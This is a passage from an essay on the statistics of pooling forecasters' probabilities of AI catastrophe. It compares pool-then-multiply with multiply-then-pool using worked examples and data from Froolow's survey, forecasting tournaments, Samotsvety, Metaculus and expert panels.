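He explained the many low estimates by pointing out that a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% would not raise the product.

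The arithmetic mean of synthetic estimates has a simpler explanation. Take two steps and n respondents, with answers a₁ to aₙ on the first step and b₁ to bₙ on the second. Averaging over every possible pairing gives

(1/n²) × sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ = (sum of all aᵢ / n) × (sum of all bⱼ / n) = ā × b̄

The sum splits into two factors because every answer on the first step is paired with every answer on the second. This is the Ann and Ben calculation, in which the four combinations averaged exactly 0.25, and the same method works for six steps. As a random sample of the combinations grows, its average approaches the average of all of them.

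In the discussion under the essay, one commenter worked out that the mean of the synthetic estimates is pool-then-multiply with the arithmetic mean, so it can be found without a simulation, and asked Froolow to check. The arithmetic means of the answers to the six steps multiplied to 9.74%, against 9.65% from the simulation. Froolow attributed the difference to missing answers, but it is also small enough to be sampling noise.

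### The "naive" 18.7%

Froolow called the 18.7% in the table a naive estimate that ignored uncertainty, and he attributed the fall to 1.6% to taking uncertainty into account. But the 18.7% is also a pool-then-multiply figure. It multiplies the geometric mean of odds for each step, so it already combines everyone's answers at one step with everyone's answers at the next.

Mixing people across steps therefore can't explain the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%. The fall comes from two changes in the kind of average.

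Replacing the geometric mean of odds with the arithmetic mean at each step lowers the product from 18.7% to about 9.7%. The geometric mean of odds gives a lot of weight to answers very close to 100%, and the survey's averages were all above 50%. For answers of 50%, 99% and 99.99%, the arithmetic mean is 83%, but the geometric mean of odds is 99%. Summarising the synthetic totals by the geometric mean of odds, instead of the arithmetic mean, then lowers the result from about 9.7% to 1.6%. Most of these totals are small, so the geometric mean of odds gives a lot of weight to those very close to zero.

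To see what mixing people does, we need a starting figure that keeps each person's answers together.

### Synthetic chains and real chains

Another commenter proposed comparing two distributions of totals, one from multiplying each person's own six answers and the other from multiplying answers from six different people. The two would match if people's answers to different steps were unrelated, so any difference would show how much the relationship between answers matters. Froolow accepted this as a rule-of-thumb check and reported the results.

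| | Synthetic chains | Respondents' own chains |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

The arithmetic means differ by 7.7 percentage points. Apart from small effects of missing answers and random sampling, this difference is the sum of all the covariance terms for the six steps. People who gave high answers on some steps tended to give high answers on others, as Carlsmith's reviewers did.

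The low answers show the same pattern. By Froolow's count, five respondents gave exactly one answer below 10%, two gave two, two gave three, and one gave four. These 19 low answers came from ten people, 24% of the respondents. If they were scattered independently, at least 37% of chains would contain one. Drawing each step from a different person therefore spreads the low answers of a few consistent sceptics over more chains, each of which gets a low total.

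Froolow acknowledged the problem in his essay, calling the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". His example was whole-brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in software. If that were the best route to AGI, it would affect both when AGI arrives and how easy it is to make safe, so it would be wrong to draw the two answers separately. He tried to adapt the method to allow for such links, and decided that the objection wasn't fatal but that a better statistician would have to make the changes.

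When a commenter pressed him, he posted a table of the correlations between respondents' answers. More were statistically significant than chance would produce, and more were positive than negative. He took the positive ones as some evidence of a general factor of optimism. Most of them involved the step about the difficulty of building safe systems, and he did not think they were strong enough to change his conclusion.

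A table like this can look reassuring even when the correlations have a large combined effect. Six steps form 15 pairs, and small covariances across all the pairs add up. Suppose the answers on every step averaged 68%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 30 percentage points. Correlations averaging about 0.25 would then raise the mean total by roughly as much as the survey respondents' answers did. With 42 respondents, a correlation has to reach about 0.3 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the table might not highlight any of them.

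Froolow also used a shorter, four-step chain. He merged disempowerment with existential catastrophe, and merged the incentives to use AGI with its exposure to powerful inputs. This chain produced fewer extremely low estimates, but the geometric mean of odds barely changed. He inferred that some correlation between steps would not alter the basic result.

This check has little power to detect the problem. Merging two steps keeps each person's answers together for that pair, but the procedure still draws the other four steps from different people. The geometric mean of probabilities also stays the same however we merge the steps, because pooling and multiplying give the same result in either order. When most totals are small, the geometric mean of odds is close to the geometric mean of probabilities, so we would expect it to barely change whether the correlations were weak or strong.

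His last defence was that the error was tolerable. Comparing the synthetic chains with the real ones, he estimated that mixing people might lower the result by about 50%, "give or take", which he considered acceptable when the uncertainty covers a factor of ten or more. The 1.6% is about 30% below the 2.3% from people's own chains, which supports his estimate. Whether most respondents' own totals are also below 3% is a separate question that counting the 42 totals would answer.

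### How much each cause contributes

The mean of respondents' own totals is 17.3%, about 11 times the headline figure of 1.6%. Part of the difference comes from taking each step from a different person, and part from summarising the totals by the geometric mean of odds instead of their ordinary mean. The size of each part depends on which change we make first.

| Order of the changes | Effect of mixing people | Effect of the geometric mean of odds |
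|---|---|---|
| Mix people, then change the average | 17.3% to 9.6%, a factor of 1.8 | 9.6% to 1.6%, a factor of 6.0 |
| Change the average, then mix people | 2.3% to 1.6%, a factor of 1.4 | 17.3% to 2.3%, a factor of 7.5 |

The changes multiply, so we can sensibly compare them on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, mixing people accounts for 15% to 25% of the fall, and using the geometric mean of odds accounts for the other 75% to 85%. The split depends more on the order of the changes if we measure it in percentage points, because mixing people removes 7.7 points if we do it first and only 0.7 if we do it second.

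Mixing matters less with the geometric mean of odds. The pooled odds are the geometric mean of everyone's probability of catastrophe divided by the geometric mean of everyone's probability of no catastrophe. Mixing people doesn't change the numerator, for the same reason that merging steps doesn't. It can change only the denominator, mostly through people with very high totals, whose probability of no catastrophe is close to zero.

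In Ann and Ben's two-step chain, replacing their two totals with the four combinations lowers the arithmetic mean from 41% to 25%, but lowers the geometric mean of odds only from 17% to 12.5%. Pooling the odds at each step before multiplying gives 25%, twice that 12.5%. So averaging synthetic estimates gives the same result as pool-then-multiply with the arithmetic mean, but not with the geometric mean of odds.

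The geometric mean of odds can be applied to the survey in the same three ways. It gives 18.7% when applied to each step, 2.3% when applied to people's own products, and 1.6% when applied to the synthetic products.

The headline figure of 1.6% is low mainly because it is a geometric mean of odds, so it depends on whether that mean is a suitable summary of the synthetic estimates. Froolow described these estimates as worlds we might live in. If there is a 5% chance that we live in a world with a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, which is more than 1.6%. One commenter made this argument with a slightly different cut-off. On Froolow's reading, the overall probability has to be the arithmetic mean, 9.65%. Another commenter noted that this figure would probably be too close to the fund's existing view to qualify for a prize.

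Froolow replied that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds, and that both averages summarized a distribution that mattered more than either. The record of the geometric mean of odds on resolved questions gives little reason to prefer it here, because almost none of the 5,000 totals was a forecast anyone had made.

The 1.6% is also sensitive to extreme answers. At a commenter's suggestion, Froolow removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers at each step and reran the simulation. The geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%.

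### Pooling each person's total

Several commenters thought Froolow should have kept each person's answers together, but not all of them objected to his average. One wanted to keep the geometric mean of odds but apply it to each person's overall estimate. If each estimate is the product of that person's own answers, this gives 2.3%, which is still under the fund's 3% threshold.

The commenter who invented Aida and Bjorn also objected to treating the steps as independent, and at first seemed to favour the arithmetic mean of people's totals, which is 17.3%, slightly above the fund's own 15%. After seeing that the correlations were smaller than expected, the commenter said the argument was against assuming total independence and using the geometric mean, rather than for using the arithmetic mean.

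Respondents also stated a total directly, and the geometric mean of odds for those totals is 23.2%, shown in the last row of the survey table. Froolow compared this with the 18.7% above it and judged that people's answers were quite consistent. But the 18.7% comes from pooled steps, so the comparison doesn't test whether individuals' totals matched their own steps. The like-for-like figure is 2.3%, about a tenth of 23.2%.

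The gap is a factor of about 13 in odds. If the same people answered all the questions, this is the geometric average of the ratio between each respondent's stated odds and the odds implied by their own steps. A few respondents whose steps multiply to a very low probability could account for much of it. Froolow's treatment of zeros would widen the gap, because he raised a stated total of 0% to 1%, while several low step answers could still multiply to one in a million. Some people may also have misread the negatively worded third step, and others may have given step answers too low for the total they believed.

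Following the advice to pool each person's total therefore gives 2.3% if we calculate the totals from their steps, or 23.2% if we use the totals people stated. This choice changes the result far more than mixing people across steps did.

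## Conditional questions in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments usually ask people directly for the total probability, which avoids the choice between pooling the forecasters' estimates first and multiplying the steps first. The choice arises again when the organisers add conditional questions, or when a reader combines answers that the organisers published separately.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

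The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them.

Rose Hadshar and the institute reported the AI results in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI risk?* (2023). They pooled the direct forecasts by taking medians. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000, and the median AI expert gave 3%.

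Nobody can check these forecasts for decades, so the organisers also asked participants to predict each other's answers and rewarded accurate predictions. Taking the median of only the best fifth at this task lowers the superforecasters' figure to 0.088% and the experts' to 0.24%, although only five experts remain. Choosing whose forecasts to combine can therefore matter as much as choosing how to combine them.

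The tournament had no conditional questions about AI extinction. The organisers asked some in a later survey, which only part of the group answered. The first row below gives only those respondents' tournament forecasts, which is why its medians are lower than 0.38% and 3%.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
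| Extinction by 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. It defined transformative AI by economic growth, requiring world output in some year to be more than 15% above its previous record.

### A ceiling on the chance of AGI

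Suppose one person held the superforecasters' median views. That person's risk of extinction would have to satisfy

P(extinction) = P(AGI) × P(extinction | AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(extinction | no AGI)

where AGI means its arrival by 2070. The last term can't be negative, so the first term can't exceed the total. Dividing gives

P(AGI) ≤ P(extinction) / P(extinction | AGI)

The ceiling on the chance of AGI by 2070 is 0.225 / 1, or 22.5%, for the superforecasters and 2 / 6, or about 33%, for the experts. Both ceilings are on the high side because they assume that AI can't cause extinction by 2100 unless AGI arrives by 2070. If the superforecasters also saw a 0.1% risk without AGI by that date, their implied chance of AGI would be about 14%.

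The tournament's own timeline forecasts are below these ceilings but test them only weakly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Those forecasts leave another 40 years, until 2070, for AGI to arrive. The Good Judgment panel of superforecasters gave a median of 40% for AGI by 2070, well above 22.5%. Anyone who accepted that 40% and put the risk given AGI at 1% would need a total of at least 0.4%.

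The superforecasters did not necessarily contradict themselves. The ceiling depends on who is in the sample, and it rises to 38% for superforecasters and 50% for experts when the numerator uses the full tournament's medians. The group of experts also differs slightly between rows of the table, since 21 gave the first forecast and 23 gave the others. Finally, medians of separate questions can be inconsistent with each other even when every individual's answers are consistent.

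The difference in wording between the two questions matters more. The tournament question counted only extinction caused by AI, while the later survey asked for the probability of human extinction, assuming AGI by 2070, without specifying a cause. Many respondents probably had AI in mind, but someone who read the question literally would have included nuclear war and everything else. The matching numerator is then the risk of extinction from any cause, for which the superforecasters' median in the full tournament was 1%. Dividing 1% by 1% gives a ceiling of 100%, so the apparently tight constraint disappears.

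### Direct totals and separate camps

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, also asked for both a total and a conditional forecast. Eleven members answered. For each question, the organiser dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds.

| Question | Group forecast | Range of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% | 3% to 91.5% |
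| AI causes an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 4% to 98% |
| AGI arrives within 20 years | 32% | 10% to 70% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 73% | 45% to 80% |

Dropping the extreme estimates had little effect here because they were at opposite ends of the range. Including them would raise the first figure from 25% to about 27% and the second from 38% to about 42%.

We can roughly check the 25% against the other rows, although nobody calculated it by multiplying estimates. The year 2070 falls between the two AGI deadlines, so someone who held all these views would put the chance of AGI by 2070 between 32% and 73%. Multiplying by 38% gives a 12% to 28% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and an AI catastrophe follows. The 25% is within this range, though the 38% covers every kind of AI catastrophe and has no deadline.

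The choice of members affected the forecasts more than the trimming did. The effective altruism movement has long given AI risk a high priority. Among the five members who had not been closely involved in it before joining, the takeover forecast was 14% and the conditional forecast 23%. The group has also not always used the same pooling rule. In October 2024, four members estimated the chance of a third world war at 10%, 10%, 40% and 12%, and Samotsvety (2024) combined their estimates with the geometric mean of probabilities. This gives 15%, as does the geometric mean of odds.

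*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) reports separate forecasts for two groups that disagreed widely, rather than pooling them. One group was 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and the other was 11 experts concerned about it. They spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 looking for the sources of their disagreement. By the end, the sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%.

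The average of these two medians is 10%, and their geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%. Neither figure reflects what either camp believes. Reporting the camps separately shows readers that a pooled answer would depend almost entirely on the pooling rule and on how many people the organisers invited from each side.

Nearly all the disagreement between the camps is about what happens after powerful AI arrives. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. If this were the first step of a chain, averaging it separately would do almost no harm, because the camps agree on it. If we treat each camp's medians as one person's views, dividing its total risk estimate by this first step leaves a risk of at most 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group.

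On those later questions, the institute found differences in worldview. Many sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. Such differences tend to make the order of pooling and multiplying matter. However, the institute had not asked how the participants' short-term forecasting questions were related to each other, and listed this as a problem for future work.

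### Conditional trees

A parallel project by the institute did ask conditional questions about a few events. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for near-term events that would change people's minds about whether AI will cause extinction by 2100. They interviewed 24 people, mostly experts, and turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters and 11 experts concerned about AI risk then considered a shortlist, though each expert saw only some of it.

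Participants estimated the probability of each event and the probability of extinction if it happened. If the product of these two numbers was not below a participant's overall probability of extinction, the survey software prompted them to revise. The same condition produced the ceilings on AGI, but here it was applied to each participant separately.

McCaslin and colleagues also measured how much each event would tell a person about extinction. If p is the person's current probability of extinction and q is the revised one after learning how the event turned out, the size of the revision is

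D(q, p) = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To find an event's value, we average D over the event's two outcomes, weighted by the person's probabilities for them. We then divide by the value of learning for certain whether extinction will occur, which is −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p). The result is the percentage of the person's uncertainty about extinction that learning the event's outcome is expected to remove.

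One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be stopping many people from voting, travelling or using their money. If that happened, the forecaster would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The formula gives a value of 25%.

The researchers calculated the value for each participant and then took the arithmetic mean. This is equivalent to multiply-then-pool, because each person's answers stay together until the last step. The superforecasters' mean for this event was 3.55%. One of the eight had a value of 25%, which accounts for about 3.1 points of that mean. McCaslin and colleagues kept the outlier because, in such a small sample, one unusual opinion may represent a real faction in a larger population.

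The researchers drew the experts' diagram differently because each expert had answered only some of the questions. They multiplied the whole group's average risk, 17%, by the average relative risk for each event. An expert's relative risk is their probability of extinction given the event, divided by their overall probability. For AI systems restricting people's rights, the average was 1.9, so the diagram shows a risk of about 32% if that happens. The researchers warn in a footnote that the probabilities in the diagram don't match the averages in their tables.

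### Why the diagram gives different results

Two invented forecasters, Hana and Ivan, show what goes wrong. Each gives some event a 10% chance. Hana is not very worried about extinction but would become much more worried if the event happened. Ivan is already very worried, and the event would not change his mind.

| | Risk | Risk if the event happens | Relative risk | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
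| Hana | 2% | 10% | 5 | 10.8% |
| Ivan | 40% | 40% | 1 | 0% |
| Average | 21% | 25% | 3 | 5.4% |

If the event happens, the two forecasters' average risk estimate rises from 21% to 25%. Multiplying their average initial estimate by their average relative risk instead gives 21% × 3, or 63%, even though neither forecaster would go above 40%.

The difference is a covariance again. Hana's risk is 19 points below average and her relative risk is 2 above it, while Ivan's risk is 19 points above average and his relative risk is 2 below. The product of the deviations is −38 points for both, which is the gap between 63% and 25%. Hana's fivefold increase should apply only to her 2%, but the diagram method applies much of it to Ivan's 40%. To get the right answer from relative risks, we have to weight each person's relative risk by their own risk. The weighted average is 50 / 42, or about 1.19, and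 21% × 1.19 = 25%.

The value of the event changes too. The event would remove 9.2% of the uncertainty for a single person who moved from 21% to 63%, compared with an average of 5.4% for Hana and Ivan.

The mismatch in the experts' real data is large enough to reverse a ranking. We can calculate the value by treating the 17%, the average relative risk and the group's probability for each event as one person's beliefs.

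| Event | Probability | Relative risk | Value from group figures | Mean of experts' own values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI restricts many people's rights by 2030 | 37% | 1.9 | about 10% | 1.3% |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | 46% | 1.5 | about 5% | 14.7% |

The restriction of rights looks about twice as informative as the absence of an aligned AGI on the group figures, but it is less than a tenth as informative on the experts' own answers. Part of the difference may arise because only five or six of the 11 experts considered each event, while the 17% comes from all of them.

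Group averages can also fail the check that every participant had to pass. The superforecasters' average probability for the restriction of rights was 16%, and their average relative risk was 13.4. Multiplying that relative risk by their average extinction risk of 0.25% gives a 3.35% risk if the event happened. Multiplying again by 16% gives 0.54%, more than twice the total risk that should include it. The average relative risk is high because of the one superforecaster with a hundredfold increase, who thought the event very unlikely. The other seven gave the event an average probability of 18%, and their risk estimates hardly changed when they assumed it would happen.

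The superforecasters' own diagram was more careful. Seven of them gave a probability for each of the 16 combinations of four events happening or not, and estimated the risk of extinction given that combination. The probabilities form a full joint distribution, so they capture how each person thought the events were related. A spreadsheet showed each participant the total risk their answers implied.

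The researchers combined the seven people's estimates by averaging the probabilities of the combinations separately from the risks within them. The combined tree gives a total risk of 0.94%. McCaslin and colleagues note that this is higher than the 0.25% in their earlier survey, and that two people had since raised their estimates, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%.

Those revisions don't seem to explain the whole increase. The eight people's risks had added up to about 2 percentage points, and the revisions added 3.5. Dividing the total of about 5.5 points among seven people gives an average of at most about 0.8%. The rest of the increase most likely comes from separate averaging, which would raise the total if the people who thought the dangerous combinations least likely also gave the highest risks within them, as the outlier did with the restriction of rights.

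### Chains of questions on Metaculus

On the forecasting site Metaculus, anyone can answer one question in a chain and skip the next. One question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* is whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to a failure of AI. The community's answer, from 468 forecasters, was 25%.

Another branch of the series covers catastrophes whose causes have no question of their own. Tamay (2021) asked how likely such a cause was to be responsible if a catastrophe occurred, and 33 forecasters gave 20.6%. The next question, which Metaculus also opened in 2021, was whether such a catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity, and 30 forecasters gave 23.9%.

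Each question has its own community forecast. A reader who wants the chance that a global catastrophe comes from such a cause and kills at least 95% of people can multiply 20.6% by 23.9% to get 4.9%. This is pool-then-multiply, with the added difficulty that different people may have answered each question. Multiply-then-pool would leave out everyone who answered only one of the two.

Metaculus later adapted the institute's project as *Conditional Trees* (2024). The series has the original extinction question, questions on four near-term events, and a conditional pair for each event. In each pair, forecasters estimate the risk of extinction if the event happens and if it doesn't. If the crowd's figures are coherent, the average of these two risks, weighted by how likely each outcome is, should equal the direct forecast. This can be tested separately for each of the four events.

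### Scenarios in the institute's expert panel

Since 2025, the institute has put more of its conditional questions to a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. Many of the questions offer scenarios for how fast AI will progress by 2030 instead of a chain of steps.

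The panel considered catastrophic risk in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference as roughly a fivefold increase, which matches the ratio of the medians for 2050 and 2100. The typical expert's own increase could be different. Suppose three people would raise their risk estimates from 1% to 10%, from 2% to 4% and from 5% to 15%. The median estimate would rise fivefold, from 2% to 10%, but the individual estimates would rise tenfold, twofold and threefold, so the median increase would be threefold.

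For a related question, the institute did calculate person by person, dividing each respondent's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by their estimate for a catastrophe from any cause, and then taking the median. With rapid progress, the median expert attributed 67% of the risk by 2100 to AI. Dividing the two group medians, 10% and 15%, happens to give the same answer. The individual method is safer because the two results can differ.

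To calculate an overall risk from the scenario forecasts, we also need the probability of each scenario. The institute's announcement *Introducing LEAP* (2025) gave the slow scenario 28%. If the risk in the intermediate scenario is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk by 2100 would be between 2% and 7.8%. But a commenter objected that the 28% was the chance that the slow scenario would match reality best of those offered. A world can be closest to the slow scenario and still differ from it in ways that affect the risk, so the 28% and the 2% may not describe the same condition. The 28% also comes from an earlier survey.

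Scenario questions have nevertheless become the Forecasting Research Institute's usual approach. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports growth forecasts conditional on rapid progress. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the panel's June and July 2026 forecasts of the benefits of AI, also by scenario. Presenting the scenarios separately, instead of weighting them into one number, lets readers apply their own view of how fast AI will progress.

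### What resolved questions show

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. That September, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual. This is good evidence for pooling answers to single questions. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, so the results give little help in choosing between their very different estimates of AI risk. Participants' short-run accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with their views on long-run risks.

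Even on these questions, the median did not beat a rule that extended current trends, though it may have beaten a rule that predicted no change. On AI, most people erred in the same direction. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
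| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge across subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four outcomes. Multiplying the experts' gives about 1 in 500. Both products are far too low because, as in the bent-coin example, a surprise on one test was evidence of faster progress, which made surprises on the others more likely.

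More recent results show the same bias. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of progress with earlier forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, but AI experts underestimated it too. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. An AI solution to one of the prize problems appeared in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

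When nearly all forecasters expect slow progress, their average forecast is also for slow progress, whichever order the analyst chooses. Their underestimate of progress is a reason to doubt old answers to steps about when powerful AI will arrive. They didn't necessarily underestimate the risk of catastrophe, since faster progress affects only some of the steps. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and GDP by now.

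Adding more forecasters can make a pooled forecast worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a Metaculus competition between AI forecasting bots and professional human forecasters. A team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by only 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by about 12 points.

None of these results tests a chain of conditional forecasts. Conditional questions are harder to score, because a forecast about what follows an event can be scored only if the event happens. The later steps in a chain towards catastrophe will therefore go unscored unless the earlier ones happen. Answering conditional questions also takes a lot of work as the number of events grows. Four events have 16 combinations of outcomes, which the superforecasters could fill in by hand, but ten events have 1,024.

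In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) suggests that AI forecasters could take on problems of that size. They now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But about a year earlier, the institute found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought they still trailed the best superforecasters on these. The institute is preparing a new test of conditional forecasting. For causal questions, it is using the strategy game Freeciv, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see how often each outcome follows. The same method could directly test pool-then-multiply against multiply-then-pool on chains of events whose true probabilities researchers can measure.

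## Group forecasts that contradict themselves

A panel can produce a combined forecast that no one person could defend. The pooled numbers may break the laws of probability, or they may obey those laws but describe a view that nobody on the panel holds. Members may also have imagined different futures when answering the same question, so their answers are not estimates of the same thing. Fixing one of these faults often leaves the others.

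### Numbers that break the laws of probability

Dietrich and List's (2014) survey *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* describes a hypothetical climate panel that considers three claims: greenhouse gas concentrations will pass a critical threshold, concentrations above that threshold cause ice-free Arctic summers, and Arctic summers will be ice-free. The third claim must be true if the first two are. Suppose three experts answer as follows.

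| | Threshold passed | Causal law holds | Ice-free summers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Expert 2 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Expert 3 | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Median | 90% | 90% | 10% |

Each expert's forecasts are coherent, but the group medians contradict each other. Anyone who gives 90% to each of the first two claims must give at least 80% to both being true, and therefore to ice-free summers, but the median for ice-free summers is 10%.

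The arithmetic means are 63%, 63% and 35%, which one person could hold without contradiction. Arithmetic means are always coherent when every expert is coherent and gives probabilities for the same events, but they can be incoherent if experts skip questions. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues give an example with two events and three judges in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*.

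| | First event | Second event | Both events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 75% | 20% | – |
| Judge 2 | 60% | – | 40% |
| Judge 3 | – | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 67.5% | 10% | 20% |

No judge has made a mistake, yet the average probability of both events happening is twice the average probability of the second event alone. This can happen on any platform that, like Metaculus, lets people choose which questions to answer.

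Chains of estimates have this problem even when every forecaster answers every question, because the steps are conditional probabilities. Multiplying Ann and Ben's average estimates for each step gave 25%, but averaging their totals gave 41%.

This contradiction can change a funding decision. The superforecasters' median estimates for the steps implied a 0.2% risk, but their median direct estimate was 1%. Suppose a funder supports only projects that remove at least 0.3 percentage points of risk, and an applicant offers to halve the chance of disempowerment. Disempowerment is one of the steps, so halving its chance halves the total risk. A funder who starts from 0.2% would expect the project to remove 0.1 points and reject it, while one who starts from 1% would expect it to remove 0.5 points and fund it.

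### Forecasts that nobody holds

A panel can avoid this contradiction by never asking its members for a total probability and reporting only the product of its pooled steps, because any list of conditional probabilities is consistent with its own product. However, every member might still reject that product.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 80% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
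| Marco | 80% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of each step | 80% | 40% | 45% | 14.4% |

Lena is certain that the second step would not happen, and Marco is certain that the third would not. Both rule out a catastrophe, but pooling their estimates step by step gives it a 14% chance. Part of this comes from Lena's 90% estimate for a later step, which assumes that the second step happens. She considers that impossible, so she could have given any number for the later step without contradicting her other answers.

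This forecast violates a condition that Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, call Zero Preservation: if every member gives an event zero probability, the group should too. Averaging the members' totals or joint distributions always satisfies this condition.

A group forecast can be a sensible summary even if no member believes it, as when one member says 30%, another says 50%, and the average is 40%. It becomes a problem when it depends on combinations of answers that no member would put together.

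Such combinations can mislead someone who is deciding which step to work on. Suppose a safeguard could limit the probability of one step to 50%. Any of Carlsmith's nine reviewers who had put that step above 50% would lower their answer to 50%, and the others would keep theirs. The table compares three such safeguards using two methods. The first applies the limit to the plain average for the step, and the second applies it to each reviewer's answer and then averages the nine totals.

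| Step limited to 50% | Share of risk removed, using step averages | Share of risk removed, reviewer by reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives | 26% | 37% |
| Trillion-dollar failures | 13% | 39% |
| Disempowerment | 6% | 35% |

When the calculation uses the average estimate for each step, limiting incentives looks four times as useful as limiting disempowerment, because the average for disempowerment is already close to the 50% limit. When it is done separately for each reviewer, the three safeguards are about equally useful, with the one against trillion-dollar failures slightly ahead. The reviewers who account for most of the total risk put disempowerment well above 50%, so the limit would lower their forecasts a great deal.

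A forecast that nobody holds is also hard to justify in public. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a policymaker who acts on a probability must be able to explain it, and that the forecaster must supply the explanation. Lena can explain her 90% and Marco his 80%, but neither can explain the 14%.

### One question, several imagined worlds

Nora and Otto each estimate the chance of catastrophe if advanced AI arrives by 2070. Both think it could arrive by scaling up today's methods or by emulating a human brain in software. Both put the chance of catastrophe at 40% if scaling produces advanced AI first and 5% if emulation does. They disagree only about how likely scaling is to work.

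| | Scaling gets there first | Emulation gets there first | Advanced AI by 2070 | Catastrophe, given advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 72% | 8% | 80% | 36.5% |
| Otto | 2% | 8% | 10% | 12% |

Otto thinks scaling is nearly hopeless, so when he assumes advanced AI exists, he mostly imagines that it came from emulation. His 12% is (2% × 40% + 8% × 5%) / 10%. Nora mostly imagines scaling, so her answer is three times as high.

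Evidence about whether scaling works would settle Nora and Otto's dispute, because they already agree about the danger on each route. Someone who saw only the last two columns would conclude that they disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and might pay for research on that question, which could not settle the dispute.

Averaging the two forecasters' estimates for each step and multiplying the averages gives 45% × 24.25%, or 10.9%. Weighting each forecaster's second-step estimate by the probability they gave of reaching that step raises the second-step average to 33.8% and the total to 15.2%, which is the average of the forecasters' own totals. But 33.8% still blends two routes, and both forecasters would put the second step at 5% if emulation came first.

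No pooling rule can separate the routes afterwards, so the organisers have to ask about each one. This takes everyone more time, because with two routes and five later steps, each forecaster has to answer ten conditional questions instead of five.

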